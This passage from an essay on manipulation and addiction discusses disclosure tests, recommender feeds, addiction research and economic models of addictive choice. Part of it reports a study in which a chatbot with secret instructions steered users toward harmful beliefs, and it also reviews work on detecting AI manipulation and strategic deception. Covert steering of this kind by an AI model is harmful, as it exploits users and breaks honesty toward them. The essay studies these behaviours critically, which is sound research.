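The man with the diary fails the disclosure test, because you would have stopped trusting him once you learned of his plan. A teacher who picks a vivid example passes the test, since her pupils can learn why she picked it and still find it convincing.

Anyone who applies the test has to decide what to reveal. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) distinguishes secrecy about the intent to influence from secrecy about the means. For example, people may know that a social media company wants them to keep watching, but not that its system holds their attention by showing them videos increasingly sympathetic to a conspiracy theory.

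Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested the effect of disclosing a chatbot's manipulation to users, with 488 participants in the United States. Each participant asked for advice from a chatbot that had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking high risks with their money. After the third reply, about half saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. They also saw labels on the replies that used manipulative tactics, and could click to see the tactic and the hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, all participants rated the truth of the belief the chatbot was promoting on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings rose by an average of 15.3 points without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them.

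Most of this influence therefore disappeared after disclosure. But the notice included a verdict as well as information, and the researchers did not check whether it would also have turned people against an honest adviser. The disclosures affected people's views of the chatbot's intentions more than their plans to follow its advice. Even with the labels, people showed no resistance in about 40% of their messages.

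The researchers could label the tactics because the chatbot planned each reply before writing it, and they had access to the plan. They also had an AI model identify tactics from the text alone, but its labels hardly matched those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other. Regulators who have only transcripts would have the same difficulty identifying tactics.

An influence can pass the test and still be illegitimate. Nagging works even when everyone knows about it. Elsa's cult could list every drug it uses on a leaflet, and the drugs would still affect anyone who took them. Disclosure protects people only if they can act on what they learn, for instance by refusing or leaving. Failing the test is stronger evidence of illegitimacy than passing it is of legitimacy, but it isn't conclusive, because a magician's trick also fails and is legitimate.

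### When nobody meant to manipulate

Most of these accounts refer to the influencer's state of mind, and a trained system may not have one. The encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests notifications and page designs and keeps those that increase purchases or time on a platform. The algorithm could arrive at a design that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it.

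One response is that the algorithm does not manipulate anyone because manipulation requires intention. But people can manipulate without a conscious plan. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously meaning to. Other philosophers say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or blame designers for taking too little care. Klenk's account extends to the algorithm most easily, because the algorithm selects designs without regard to whether they give users reasons. The designers' conduct may be enough for judging legitimacy, since a company that has seen which design its system selected and kept it running has chosen to use that design.

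Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and review ways to observe each.

| Feature | What it means for a machine | How to look for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the reward the system gets in training | Draw a causal diagram and look for a path from the system's actions, through a change in the person, to its reward | The system may never act on the incentive |
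| Intent | The system behaves as if planning how its influence will serve an objective | Change the effect of its actions and see whether it adapts to keep its influence | Researchers disagree about what counts as planning |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Test how well they understand the system or predict its behaviour | It is unclear which facts they need to know |
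| Harm | People end up worse off than they would have been otherwise | Estimate how they would have changed without the system | Deciding what is worse requires a value judgement |

Incentives are the easiest of these to examine before a product's release. A system rewarded for months of viewing has an incentive to build a viewing habit, while one rewarded only for the next click does not. Carroll and colleagues note the irony that platforms have considered long-term measures partly to reduce clickbait. However, an incentive to change people is not a fault in itself. A program that chooses maths exercises needs an incentive to change what pupils believe to be useful.

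A system that tries actions at random may occasionally do something manipulative, and the test for intent helps to distinguish such accidents from a pattern. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use a similar idea for deception. They call a system strategically deceptive if it can produce true statements but produces misleading ones when rewards or instructions favour them. Researchers can check this without deciding whether the system has beliefs or intentions.

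Harm is the least satisfactory of the four, because manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits someone. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may have supported her autonomy, yet it would have been better to help her another way. Renzo explains the wrong in terms of dignity, since Irving used her reasoning as a tool for an end he had set. Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy explains much here. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person might welcome some manipulation, as in courtship. Sunstein's earlier paper mentions autonomy and dignity, but its main objection concerns welfare, because people usually know their own interests better than a manipulator does.

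Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) combine several of these concerns in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*. They want relationships with assistants to be beneficial, preserve autonomy and not rest on unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence. The last condition could count against Ruth's companion even if every evening with it was pleasant, though someone would have to decide how much attachment is unwarranted.

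### Finley's feed

Sunstein's first test case is nearly the same as Finley's. A platform's AI learns which videos each user is likely to click on, the company aims to maximise engagement, and some users seem to become addicted.

The videos gave Finley reasons to like the music, so the feed did not bypass Finley's reason. But if the company trained the system only to increase viewing, it was indifferent in Klenk's sense. Finley would have seen poker videos if those had held Finley's attention longer. Daniel's friend, by contrast, presumably took him to a concert because the friend thought the music was worth hearing.

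Suppose the app tells Finley, "We showed you jazz because people like you then watch for forty minutes longer." Finley might be annoyed, but the music would sound the same, so the influence on Finley's taste probably passes the disclosure test. The late-night viewing comes closer to manipulation. Staying up until one against one's own judgement is the kind of mistake Noggle describes, and the feed may work by encouraging it. Telling Finley this might not stop it. If the company's figures showed that many viewers stayed up later than they had planned, and the company left the feed unchanged, the excuse that nobody intended the effect would be very weak.

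## Experiments and population studies on addiction

Frankfurt's three addicts were hypothetical, and none could resist the drug. Researchers have offered real drug users money instead of drugs, offered rats the company of other rats instead of drugs, and followed up soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam. The results suggest that few addicted people are as helpless as Frankfurt's three, and that people can pursue something intensely without enjoying it any more than they used to. The second finding is a problem for inferring people's preferences from their behavior.

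### Who counts as addicted

The standard American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, has no general diagnosis called addiction. Doctors use it to diagnose substance use disorder, from eleven symptoms.

| Kind of symptom | Symptoms in the past year |
|---|---|
| Poor control | Taking more than intended, or for longer; wanting or trying to cut down and failing; spending a great deal of time on the drug; craving |
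| Damage to social life | Failing in duties at work, school or home; carrying on despite conflict with other people; giving up important activities |
| Risk | Using in dangerous situations; carrying on despite knowing that the drug is harming one's body or mind |
| Bodily adaptation | Tolerance, which means needing more for the same effect; withdrawal |

Two or three symptoms are diagnosed as a mild disorder, four or five as moderate, and six or more as severe. A student who often drinks more than she meant to, and keeps drinking although her flatmates complain, could already have a mild disorder. Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021), in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, define addiction as an inability to regulate one's own use, and note that researchers usually reserve the word for moderate and severe cases. But nobody has established how many symptoms amount to addiction. Much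 of the argument about whether addicted people can stop depends on how severe the cases in each study were.

Being unable to stop is not one of the eleven symptoms. Frankfurt's willing addict could have a severe disorder because of craving, tolerance, withdrawal, lost time, neglected duties and abandoned hobbies, without ever wishing to cut down. A diagnosis therefore doesn't show whether someone endorses the desire, though it can be some evidence about their responsiveness to reasons, since people who carry on despite knowing the harm fail to act on a reason they recognise, as John does in the bar.

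### When wanting outgrows liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that people with an addiction may pursue something without enjoying it, because the brain produces the pull of a reward and the pleasure of it in different ways. They review the evidence in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). They put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the pull that a reward, or a reminder of it, has on attention and action. This pull differs from a considered wish, and people may be unaware of it. Liking is the pleasure people feel when they get the reward.

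In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge tested this by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. He and his colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas of some rats. The animals stopped eating, drinking or pursuing any other reward, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Rats whose dopamine system was stimulated pursued food harder but showed no more sign of enjoying it.

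The theory of addiction combines this result with a second finding. Repeated, intermittent drug use can make the dopamine system of a vulnerable person overreact to the drug and to reminders of it, and the change can last for years. "Wanting" therefore grows while liking stays the same or falls, which would explain why people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Only some users are affected, and Robinson and Berridge cite an estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted.

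In the most extreme demonstration, also in rats, experimenters stimulated a brain region called the amygdala whenever the animals met a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but these rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although nothing suggested that they had come to enjoy the shocks.

Human evidence is less dramatic. In one study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high. So most addicted people probably still enjoy their drug, but the balance between wanting and enjoying it changes. Patients taking medicines for Parkinson's disease provide a closer parallel to the rats. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, such as urges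 to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients crave the medicine itself and visit several neurologists to get more, but do not like it more than other patients do.

People can also be wrong about what they are choosing. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

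Other neuroscientists disagree about the mechanism. Nora Volkow, the director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), and her colleagues have argued that addiction dulls the dopamine system, so that people get less pleasure from everything. George Koob holds that addicted people mainly take drugs to escape distress. Robinson and Berridge reply that people also relapse when they are not distressed, and that a fall in dopamine receptors may result from heavy use rather than cause it. The dispute is unsettled, but people could "want" a drug without liking it under more than one account of the brain.

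If people can want something without liking it, their repeated choices are weak evidence that the thing is good for them or that they would choose it on reflection. For example, a man with no interest in casinos might start taking medicine for Parkinson's disease and then begin gambling three times a week. His visits show that he wants to gamble, and he may sincerely say he loves it, since people tend to explain what they do by assuming they enjoy it. But the desire began when he started the medicine, and it might go away if his doctor changed the dose. If the doctor warned him about this risk, nobody has wronged him, but the casino would do wrong if it learned which customers took the medicine and sent them vouchers.

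A product might produce a similar imbalance without any drug. Robinson and Berridge report that rats find a signal more attractive when food follows it half the time than when food always follows it. Finley's feed also offers uncertain rewards, because only some of the videos are good. Researchers therefore have reason to measure both wanting and liking in people who use such products, as some have done with users of AI companions.

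### Offering drug users money

If addicted people could not resist a drug, they would take it whatever else was on offer. Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, tested this by offering experienced users a drug or an alternative. In *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (Hart 2000), four women and two men who smoked cocaine stayed in a research unit. At the start of each session, they received a sample of the day's dose and a $5 voucher, for money on some days and merchandise on others. They then chose between the dose and the voucher five times. They chose cocaine more often when the dose was larger, and less often when the alternative was money than when it was merchandise.

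Hart's laboratory later varied the amount of money in a study of amphetamines. Kirkpatrick, Gunderson and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans*, recruited thirteen men who used methamphetamine about nine days a month. On the first day of each two-day block, each man received a dose to sniff and some money, $5 for seven of the men and $20 for the other six. On the second day, he had ten chances to earn a tenth of either the dose or the money by clicking a mouse. The first choice of either kind took 50 clicks, and a tenth choice of the same kind took 2,800.

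The men offered $5 took the drug on 41% of their choices, and those offered $20 on 17%. Each choice was worth 50 cents to the first group and $2 to the second. This small difference had a strikingly large effect on how often these regular users took the drug.

These experiments are too small to tell us much about severe addiction. Only three of the thirteen men met the criteria for methamphetamine dependence, and none was seeking treatment. The men arrived sober in the morning at a hospital research unit, where nobody else was using around them. Money can also buy drugs later, so a man who took the $20 had not necessarily given up the drug. This might partly explain why Hart's cocaine smokers preferred money to merchandise. Still, the results show that regular users do not always take a drug when someone offers it.

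### Rats with something better to do

For decades, most laboratory rats that took cocaine had nothing else to do. *Understanding Addiction Using Animal Models* reports that when Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, 94% preferred the sweet water. The team's own paper, *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, also describes 24 rats that already had a stable preference for the cocaine lever. These rats quickly changed their preference once the other lever delivered saccharin, so the choice of sweet water was not because the rats had never learned to like cocaine.

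In *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats that had learned to take heroin or methamphetamine choose between the drug and time with another rat. The rats consistently chose the other rat, regardless of their sex, the drug, the dose, how long they had gone without it, or their score on a rat version of the psychiatric criteria for addiction. Volkow's own institute, NIDA, ran the experiment and presented it as evidence of why social support matters in treatment, alongside medication (NIDA 2018).

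The rats' preference for company weakened when they had to wait for it or when the experimenters punished them for choosing it. Other animals have chosen drugs over food, sometimes to their own harm. *Preclinical Determinants of Drug Choice under Concurrent Schedules of Drug Self-Administration* describes rhesus monkeys that had to choose between food and cocaine injections. Over eight days they chose cocaine almost every time and lost 6–10% of their body weight. Heilig and colleagues mention an older experiment in which chimpanzees normally preferred a banana to morphine, but preferred morphine when in withdrawal.

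*Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, a recent study of cocaine and sugar, concludes that both sets of results are probably right. Rats have a strong drive for non-drug rewards, but experimenters can overcome it by changing the doses, the effort required or the delays. No single experiment can therefore show how much control a drug has over an animal, let alone a person. The experiments show that this control depends heavily on the alternative rewards available, which philosophers usually leave out when they describe addicts.

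### Paying people not to use drugs

Some clinics pay patients for each drug-free urine sample, a treatment called contingency management. Stephen Higgins and colleagues tested it in 1994 with forty cocaine-dependent adults. Everyone received the same counselling, but a randomly chosen half could also earn vouchers for goods. The vouchers' value rose with each consecutive clean sample and dropped back to its starting level after a positive one. In the voucher group, 75% of patients completed the 24-week programme, compared with 40% in the other group. The longest continuous period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6.0 weeks in the other.

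Nancy Petry and colleagues ran a larger trial at eight clinics in 2005 with 415 people who used stimulants. Some patients could draw for prizes when they gave clean samples, while the others received only the usual care. About 19% of those offered prizes stayed abstinent for the full twelve weeks, compared with 5% of the others.

Both sides of the debate about addiction can use these figures. A chance of a prize made sustained abstinence nearly four times as common, whereas a prize seems unlikely to reduce the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. But four out of five patients did not stay abstinent for twelve weeks, although they had come for treatment and knew what they would earn.

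The size of the payments is the most puzzling part, because cocaine had already threatened many of these patients' jobs, marriages and health, which are worth far more than a voucher. One difference is that a voucher is certain and immediate, while the loss of a job is uncertain and in the future. Economists have built models of addictive choice around such differences. *What does a dollar mean to you?* also suggests adding rewards that matter to the individual patient, based partly on Venniro's work with rats, but this proposal remains hypothetical.

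### Heroin users who came home

In 1971 President Nixon feared that thousands of heroin-addicted soldiers were about to return from Vietnam. The army began testing soldiers' urine before they left, and anyone who tested positive had to go through detoxification and go home about two weeks late. The sociologist Lee Robins then drew a random sample of 450 enlisted men who returned that September, and another 450 who had tested positive. Her team interviewed 95% of them 8–12 months after their return and asked for urine samples.

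Hall and Weier (2016), in *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*, went back to the original reports because later writers had quoted them selectively. In the random sample of veterans, 34% had used heroin in Vietnam, and about 20% had used heroin or opium heavily enough to have withdrawal symptoms for at least two days. After coming home, 10% used heroin at least once, but just under 1% became addicted again. At the time, follow-up studies of treated heroin addicts in the United States found that over 90% relapsed within a year.

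Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, report that 5% relapsed in the first ten months. This is compatible with the 1% figure, because the 1% is a share of all returning soldiers and the 5% is a share of those who had been addicted in Vietnam.

Most of the men said heroin was easy to get where they lived in the United States. They avoided it because they feared addiction, ill health and arrest, and because their families and friends strongly disapproved. It was also a much worse bargain than in Vietnam, where a day's supply of almost pure heroin cost about $6 and most users smoked it. In the United States, a $20 bag was less than 10% pure, so injecting was the only efficient way to use it, and few of the men had ever injected.

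Robins's findings refute the idea that heroin addiction always lasts, but Hall and Weier give reasons to interpret them cautiously. Most of the soldiers had used heroin for under a year and less than daily. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other American heroin addicts. Many veterans also turned to alcohol, and three years after their return more than a third had serious problems with it. Some had perhaps switched to a drug that was cheaper, legal and more acceptable to their families.

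### How many people stop, and who gets counted

The psychologist Gene Heyman has argued that Vietnam was less exceptional than it seems, because most people who become addicted eventually stop. Satel and Lilienfeld summarise the surveys behind this claim. In a survey of 19,000 Americans from the early 1980s, more than half of those who had become dependent on a drug by age 24 later reported no symptoms, and by age 37 the figure was about 75%. In two later national surveys, 77% and 86% of people who had once been addicted to drugs or alcohol reported no such problem in the past year. Many of them never had treatment.

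Doctors get a different impression because people who stop on their own do not come to clinics. NIDA puts the relapse rate among treated patients at 40–60%. Satel and Lilienfeld call the view that these patients are typical a "clinician's illusion." Fenton and Wiers agree in *Free Will, Black Swans and Addiction* (2016) that severe cases are more likely to reach a clinic, and that these patients often have many other problems.

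Heilig and colleagues reply that surveys have the opposite problem, because they count many people who were never really addicted. They cite a study in which trained interviewers asked people about their lifetime history of alcohol dependence, then asked again five years later. Anyone correctly diagnosed the first time should have received the same diagnosis the second time. Among people recruited from treatment units, 90% of women and 95% of men did, compared with only about 30% of women and 65% of men in the general population. Some of the recovery found in surveys may therefore reflect people forgetting their symptoms or changing a borderline answer.

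Even in a survey that Heyman's side cites, nearly 10% of people with alcohol dependence did not recover during the study. About 12.5% of the population had been dependent at some time, so this is more than 1% of American adults. The same analysis left out opioids. Heilig and colleagues report that fewer than 30% of surviving opioid addicts achieve stable abstinence after 10–30 years, and that opioid addicts die at about fifteen times the rate of the general population. Surveys exclude people who have died, so they make recovery look more common than it is.

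The data support Heyman about most people who ever meet the criteria, and Heilig and colleagues about the most severely affected. Any single recovery rate for "addiction" depends on how severe a case must be to count.

### Brain disease or choice

The National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) defines addiction as a chronic, relapsing brain disease in which people compulsively seek and use drugs despite the harm. Frank and Nagel (2017), in *Addiction and Moralization*, quote the institute's reasoning that drugs change the structure and working of the brain, sometimes for a long time. Satel and Lilienfeld object that learning a language also changes the brain. They argue that the important question is whether the change stops people from altering their behaviour when they can foresee the consequences, as Alzheimer's disease does but addiction rarely does.

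Heyman calls addiction a disorder of choice. Volkow once said she had never met an addicted person who wanted to be addicted, but Heyman does not think this shows that anything compels them to take drugs. "We can imagine an addict choosing to get high each day," he writes, "though not choosing to be an addict." The drug may seem better than the alternatives each day, and the person ends up with a life they would never have chosen as a whole.

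The two sides of the debate over whether addiction is a brain disease are closer than their slogans suggest. Heilig and colleagues defend the term "brain disease" but accept that most addicted people can choose well much of the time. They use "compulsive" to mean that changes in the brain make harmful choices more probable, even when better options are available, not that a person cannot do otherwise. On the other side, Satel and Lilienfeld accept that these changes limit people's capacity for choice without destroying it. The two sides still disagree about whether most addicted people have normal brains in bad circumstances or altered brains that would lead them to choose badly in ordinary ones.

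The debate is heated partly for political reasons. Volkow and her colleagues present the disease view as the humane alternative to punishing addicts. Heather (2017), in *Is Addiction a Brain Disease or a Moral Failing?*, answers that there are other options, since one can explain behaviour scientifically without calling it a disease or blaming anyone. He seems right, and the label matters little for judging influence. A company that deliberately made people's harmful choices more probable would deserve some blame whether or not anyone called the result a disease.

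Richard Holton and Berridge use the split between "wanting" and liking to explain Burdman's observation that addictive desires persist even when the person disapproves of them. People can still resist these desires, but only through self-control. Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy (2015) describe two related proposals in *Alternative Models of Addiction*. Dill and Holton distinguish ordinary choices from those driven by craving, and Henden and colleagues argue that addictive behaviour can be both voluntary and compulsive.

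Chandra Sripada emphasizes how often cravings recur. Suppose a woman who has given up smoking has twenty cravings a day and resists each one with a probability of 99%. Her chance of resisting all 140 cravings in a week is 0.99^140, or about 24%. She will probably smoke within the week, even though her self-control is excellent and no single craving is close to irresistible. This calculation assumes that the cravings are independent, which is unlikely, since a bad day makes several of them harder to resist. Robinson and Berridge reach a similar view, adding that stress can suddenly strengthen an urge. They call the result a "motivational compulsion" and compare it with the way food dominates a starving person's thoughts.

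Hanna Pickard doubts that one mechanism explains every case of addiction. Her recent book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, takes its title from the early experiments on isolated rats. She stresses people's reasons for using drugs, such as relief from misery or a sense of who they are, and argues that these differ from person to person. Her account fits the experiments with company and sweet water better than a purely chemical one does. It also implies that two people with the same diagnosis could get different results on every test of autonomy, because one may be fighting a craving he hates while the other sees nothing in her life that would make it worth stopping.

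Fenton and Wiers also expect addicted people to vary, but by degree. At one extreme are patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of brain damage that heavy drinkers can develop. Such a patient may sincerely resolve to stop drinking and then forget the resolution, and so has largely lost the power to choose. Most addicted people, in their view, fall between these patients and people whose brains are unaffected.

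### People who change their minds

Frankfurt's unwilling addict condemns his desire even as he gives in to it. Neil Levy thinks this rarely happens. On his account, a woman who has resolved to stop drinking usually changes her mind when the moment comes. She sincerely decides that one evening won't matter, or that she deserves a drink after the week she has had, and by morning she thinks the opposite again. Her problem is that her judgements change too often for her to carry out a plan, and Frankfurt would have to call her unwilling in the morning and willing in the evening.

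In *Addiction, Responsibility, and Ego Depletion* (2011), Levy explained the change with a theory then popular in psychology, that self-control draws on a limited supply and people who have used it up become worse at resisting whatever comes next. In the best-known experiment, from 1998, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolate gave up sooner on impossible puzzles. Levy suggested that resisting a drug also depletes the supply, and that people who have run low tend to revise their judgement in favour of the temptation.

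Large replications have since weakened the case for the theory. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same depletion experiment on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. In 2021, a second project with 36 laboratories and about 3,500 people also found almost no effect. These experiments used tasks that lasted minutes, so they don't show that months of resisting heroin leave people unchanged. But Levy can no longer cite the laboratory effect as an established mechanism.

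Addicted people change their minds whether or not the effort of resisting wears them down. Heilig and colleagues also describe addicted people's preferences as unstable, with sincere vows that the next lapse reverses. "Wanting" that flares up at the sight of a bottle could produce this pattern, and so could the extra weight that people give to immediate rewards. Levy himself offered a different explanation in *Addiction as a Disorder of Belief* (2014), which draws on research into how the brain makes predictions. But he loses the idea that the effort of resisting itself wears people down, which would have made a long struggle a good excuse for the lapse at the end of it. Without that idea, we need some other reason to think that a woman who lapses at nine in the evening is less in charge of herself then than she was at breakfast.

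It is also hard to check how common such changes of mind are. A person who lapses while thinking "I shouldn't" may give the same account the next day as one who lapses while thinking "tonight is different". Researchers would have to ask people at the moment of use, when few want to answer questions.

### Endorsement, reasons and exit

This evidence weakens the endorsement test but does not make it useless. Levy's drinker would pass it in the evening and fail it in the morning, so the result can depend on when the question is asked, as it did for Ruth. It can also depend on where. Robinson and Berridge mention flight attendants who smoke but hardly crave cigarettes on a long flight until it is about to land. A person asked about her habit where she cannot indulge it may therefore describe a weaker desire than she will feel that night. And the cocaine users who thought both buttons were worthless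 could not have endorsed or rejected a preference they did not know they had. An investigator should compare what people say with a record of what they did, and ask separately how much they enjoyed it. If use keeps rising while enjoyment stays flat, their approval deserves less weight.

For the reasons test, the experiments support Burdman's view that control is a matter of degree. Hardly anyone is completely unresponsive to reasons, since a few dollars or a urine test before a flight home can change what people do. Because almost every addicted person would count as weakly responsive, it is more informative to measure how large, certain and immediate a reason must be to change their behaviour. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' two sums of money provide a crude measure of this kind. A researcher could study an app in the same way, by offering people various amounts to stay off it for an evening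 and testing whether the amount needed rises after months of use.

These findings affect the exit test most, because whether people can leave depends on what they would be leaving for. The veterans went home to families and jobs, and Venniro's rats could choose the company of another rat. Ruth has a choir that would welcome her, but someone without one would find the same app harder to give up. Poor alternatives are not usually the influencer's fault, unless the influencer helped remove better ones, as Elsa's cult would if it cut her off from her friends.

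People who leave also have to keep deciding to stay away. A woman can delete an app in two seconds and then have to decide twenty times a day not to reinstall it. If reminders from the company doubled the number of times she felt the urge, her chance of staying away for a week would fall from 24% to about 6% by Sripada's calculation, even though she could easily ignore any one reminder.

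## Economic models of addictive choice

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, trace this practice to two principles. Individual sovereignty means that each person is the best judge of what is good for them, and revealed preference means that their choices show what they judge to be good. Together, they imply that a heroin user has weighed the costs against the benefits and that nobody else is entitled to call the choice a mistake. This is hard to accept if people can pursue a drug without enjoying it any more than before. Economists who model addiction therefore disagree about which choices reveal a preference, and so about which influences do harm.

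### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, keep both principles. In their model, a person's satisfaction at any moment, u, depends on current use of the addictive good (c), on other goods (y), and on a stock of past use (S). In the simplest version, the stock grows with use and fades at a constant rate f:

change in S = c − fS

If Finley watches ten hours of jazz videos a week and a fifth of the stock fades each week, the stock levels off at 50, where the ten new hours just replace what is lost. Finley then chooses a plan for a whole lifetime that maximises total satisfaction, discounting later moments at a constant rate σ:

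U = ∫ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt

Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if using more of it now leads that person to use more later. Past use makes present use more valuable, but a person with foresight also counts the future harm from adding to the stock of past use. The "full price" is the market price plus the money value of that harm. Addiction is possible when past use raises the value of present use by more than it raises the full price, which happens when (σ + 2f) × α_cS is greater than −α_SS. Here α_cS measures how much the stock raises the value of further use, and α_SS, which is negative, measures how fast the harm grows as the stock does. People who care little about the future have a high σ and so are more prone to harmful addictions.

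The model explains some behaviour that looks irrational. A divorce or a war can raise someone's stock or their need for the drug, and they may stay addicted after the stress ends. Consumption tends to climb when the stock is above a threshold and collapse once it falls below, so strong addictions end abruptly.

The definition also covers jogging, religion and music, which Becker and Murphy call beneficial addictions when past use raises later satisfaction or earnings. Finley's love of jazz could be one. But Becker and Murphy assume that preferences are stable, so in their model the feed only added to Finley's stock of past consumption and never changed Finley's preferences. We therefore cannot use the model to ask whether the feed changed them legitimately.

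An economist who accepts Becker and Murphy's model of rational addiction can treat every choice as reflecting the person's preferences, including a smoker's thousandth cigarette. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that they would be unhappier still if someone stopped them from using. On this view, the clearest harmful influence is misleading people about the full price of using, which includes future harm, as a tobacco company does if it hides evidence about cancer. Offering an informed adult a free first dose, by contrast, would be a gift. Becker and Murphy cite as evidence of foresight that Americans smoked 34% fewer cigarettes per head eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. This shows that many smokers respond to reasons, but it doesn't show that those who carried on were following a plan.

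### Plans that people reverse

In 2001, Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, ran a better test of foresight. American states often pass a cigarette tax some months before it takes effect, and birth records show how much new mothers smoked. The mothers smoked less once a state had passed a tax, even before they had to pay it. But a person can foresee a tax correctly and still break tomorrow's resolution. Gruber and Köszegi therefore combined Becker and Murphy's model with a formula from the economist David Laibson, in which a person at time t maximises

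U_t + β(δU_{t+1} + δ²U_{t+2} + …)

U_t is satisfaction now, and δ is an ordinary discount for each period of delay. When the extra factor β is less than 1, it further reduces the weight of all future satisfaction, which is called present bias.

Suppose an extra hour of videos late at night would give Finley 6 units of pleasure and cause 9 units of tiredness the next day. Let β be 0.6, a value Laibson has used, and let δ be 1.

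| When Finley decides | Pleasure | Tiredness | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That morning | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 | −1.8 | Stop at eleven |
| At eleven that night | 6 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 | +0.6 | Keep watching |

Finley has learned nothing new during the day. The pleasure has simply become immediate while the tiredness is still in the future.

If the videos had been worth only 5 units, Finley would have gone to bed, since 5 is less than 5.4. By improving the videos from 5 to 6, the company gets Finley to stay up, which is 1.8 units worse than going to bed by Finley's valuation in the morning. In Becker and Murphy's model, a better product cannot harm an informed user in this way.

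Economists call people naive if they don't expect to reverse their plans, and sophisticated if they do. Many young smokers seem naive. Gruber and Köszegi cite a survey of American high-school seniors who smoked, in which 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a pack a day, those who expected to quit were no more likely to have quit than those who expected to keep smoking. Other smokers seem sophisticated, such as people in one study who tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit.

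Gruber and Köszegi judge welfare by people's long-run preferences, meaning those that remain when present bias (β) is removed. A smoker voting today on a tax that starts tomorrow would use these preferences. By this standard, we can trust choices about the future more than choices about the present. Companies can harm people by bringing pleasures forward and delaying the harms, or by helping them escape their commitments. For example, if one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling the antidote. Gruber and Köszegi call the harm people do to their future selves an "internality". They estimate that a pack of cigarettes costs a smoker about $30 in lost life, and that even modest present bias justifies an additional tax of at least a dollar a pack.

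Gruber and Köszegi partly answer the question of why a person's plan in the morning should outrank their choice that night. They argue that a small tax makes a smoker better off by the preferences they hold at every moment. Today's smoker loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less today, because the last cigarette was barely worth having, and gains from smoking less in future. This argument supports only a small tax.

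The long-run standard also ignores where plans come from. Suppose Elsa resolves every night to get up at five for the cult's chanting but sleeps until eight. By this standard, her mistake is sleeping in, and the leader who drags her out of bed is helping her.

It is also uncertain how many smokers are present-biased. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2023), in *Eggs When Young, Chicken When Old*, studied Russian smokers and rejected the hypothesis of present bias in both young people and adults, although the young discounted the future much more than adults did. If they are right, a teenager who starts smoking may be following a short-sighted plan that he never reverses. Gruber and Köszegi's data were too imprecise to distinguish their model from Becker and Murphy's.

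### Mistakes that cues trigger

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) argues that much drug use is a mistake and so does not reveal what the person prefers. The paper compares it to the mistake Americans in London make when they look left before stepping into the road. They are often hit by traffic, but nobody thinks they want to be. In the paper's model, people usually choose in a "cold" mode, in which they pick what they most prefer. A cue such as the smell of a bar can put an addicted person into a "hot" mode, in which they use the drug whatever they prefer. The paper's explanation is that part of the brain learns to forecast far more pleasure from drugs than they deliver, which is close to Robinson and Berridge's account of "wanting".

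People in the model know about this weakness and try to manage it. In each period they choose between going where the drug is, staying away from it, and entering rehabilitation. The appendix to Bernheim and Rangel's paper gives the value of being in addictive state s, which in simplified notation is

V_s = the highest available value of u + pb + δ[(1 − p)V_{s−1} + pV_{s+1}]

Here u is how good the chosen way of life is, b is the additional benefit of using, and p is the chance of using. The value of p is 1 for someone who intends to use, the chance that a cue triggers the hot mode for someone who intends to abstain, and 0 for someone in rehabilitation. Using moves the person to a more addicted state, and abstaining moves them to a less addicted one.

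Suppose a woman is trying not to drink, b is 2, and ending the week one state up is worth 20 less to her than ending it one state down. Then each option is worth u + 2p − 20p, plus a constant that is the same for all of them.

| Choice | u | Chance of drinking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
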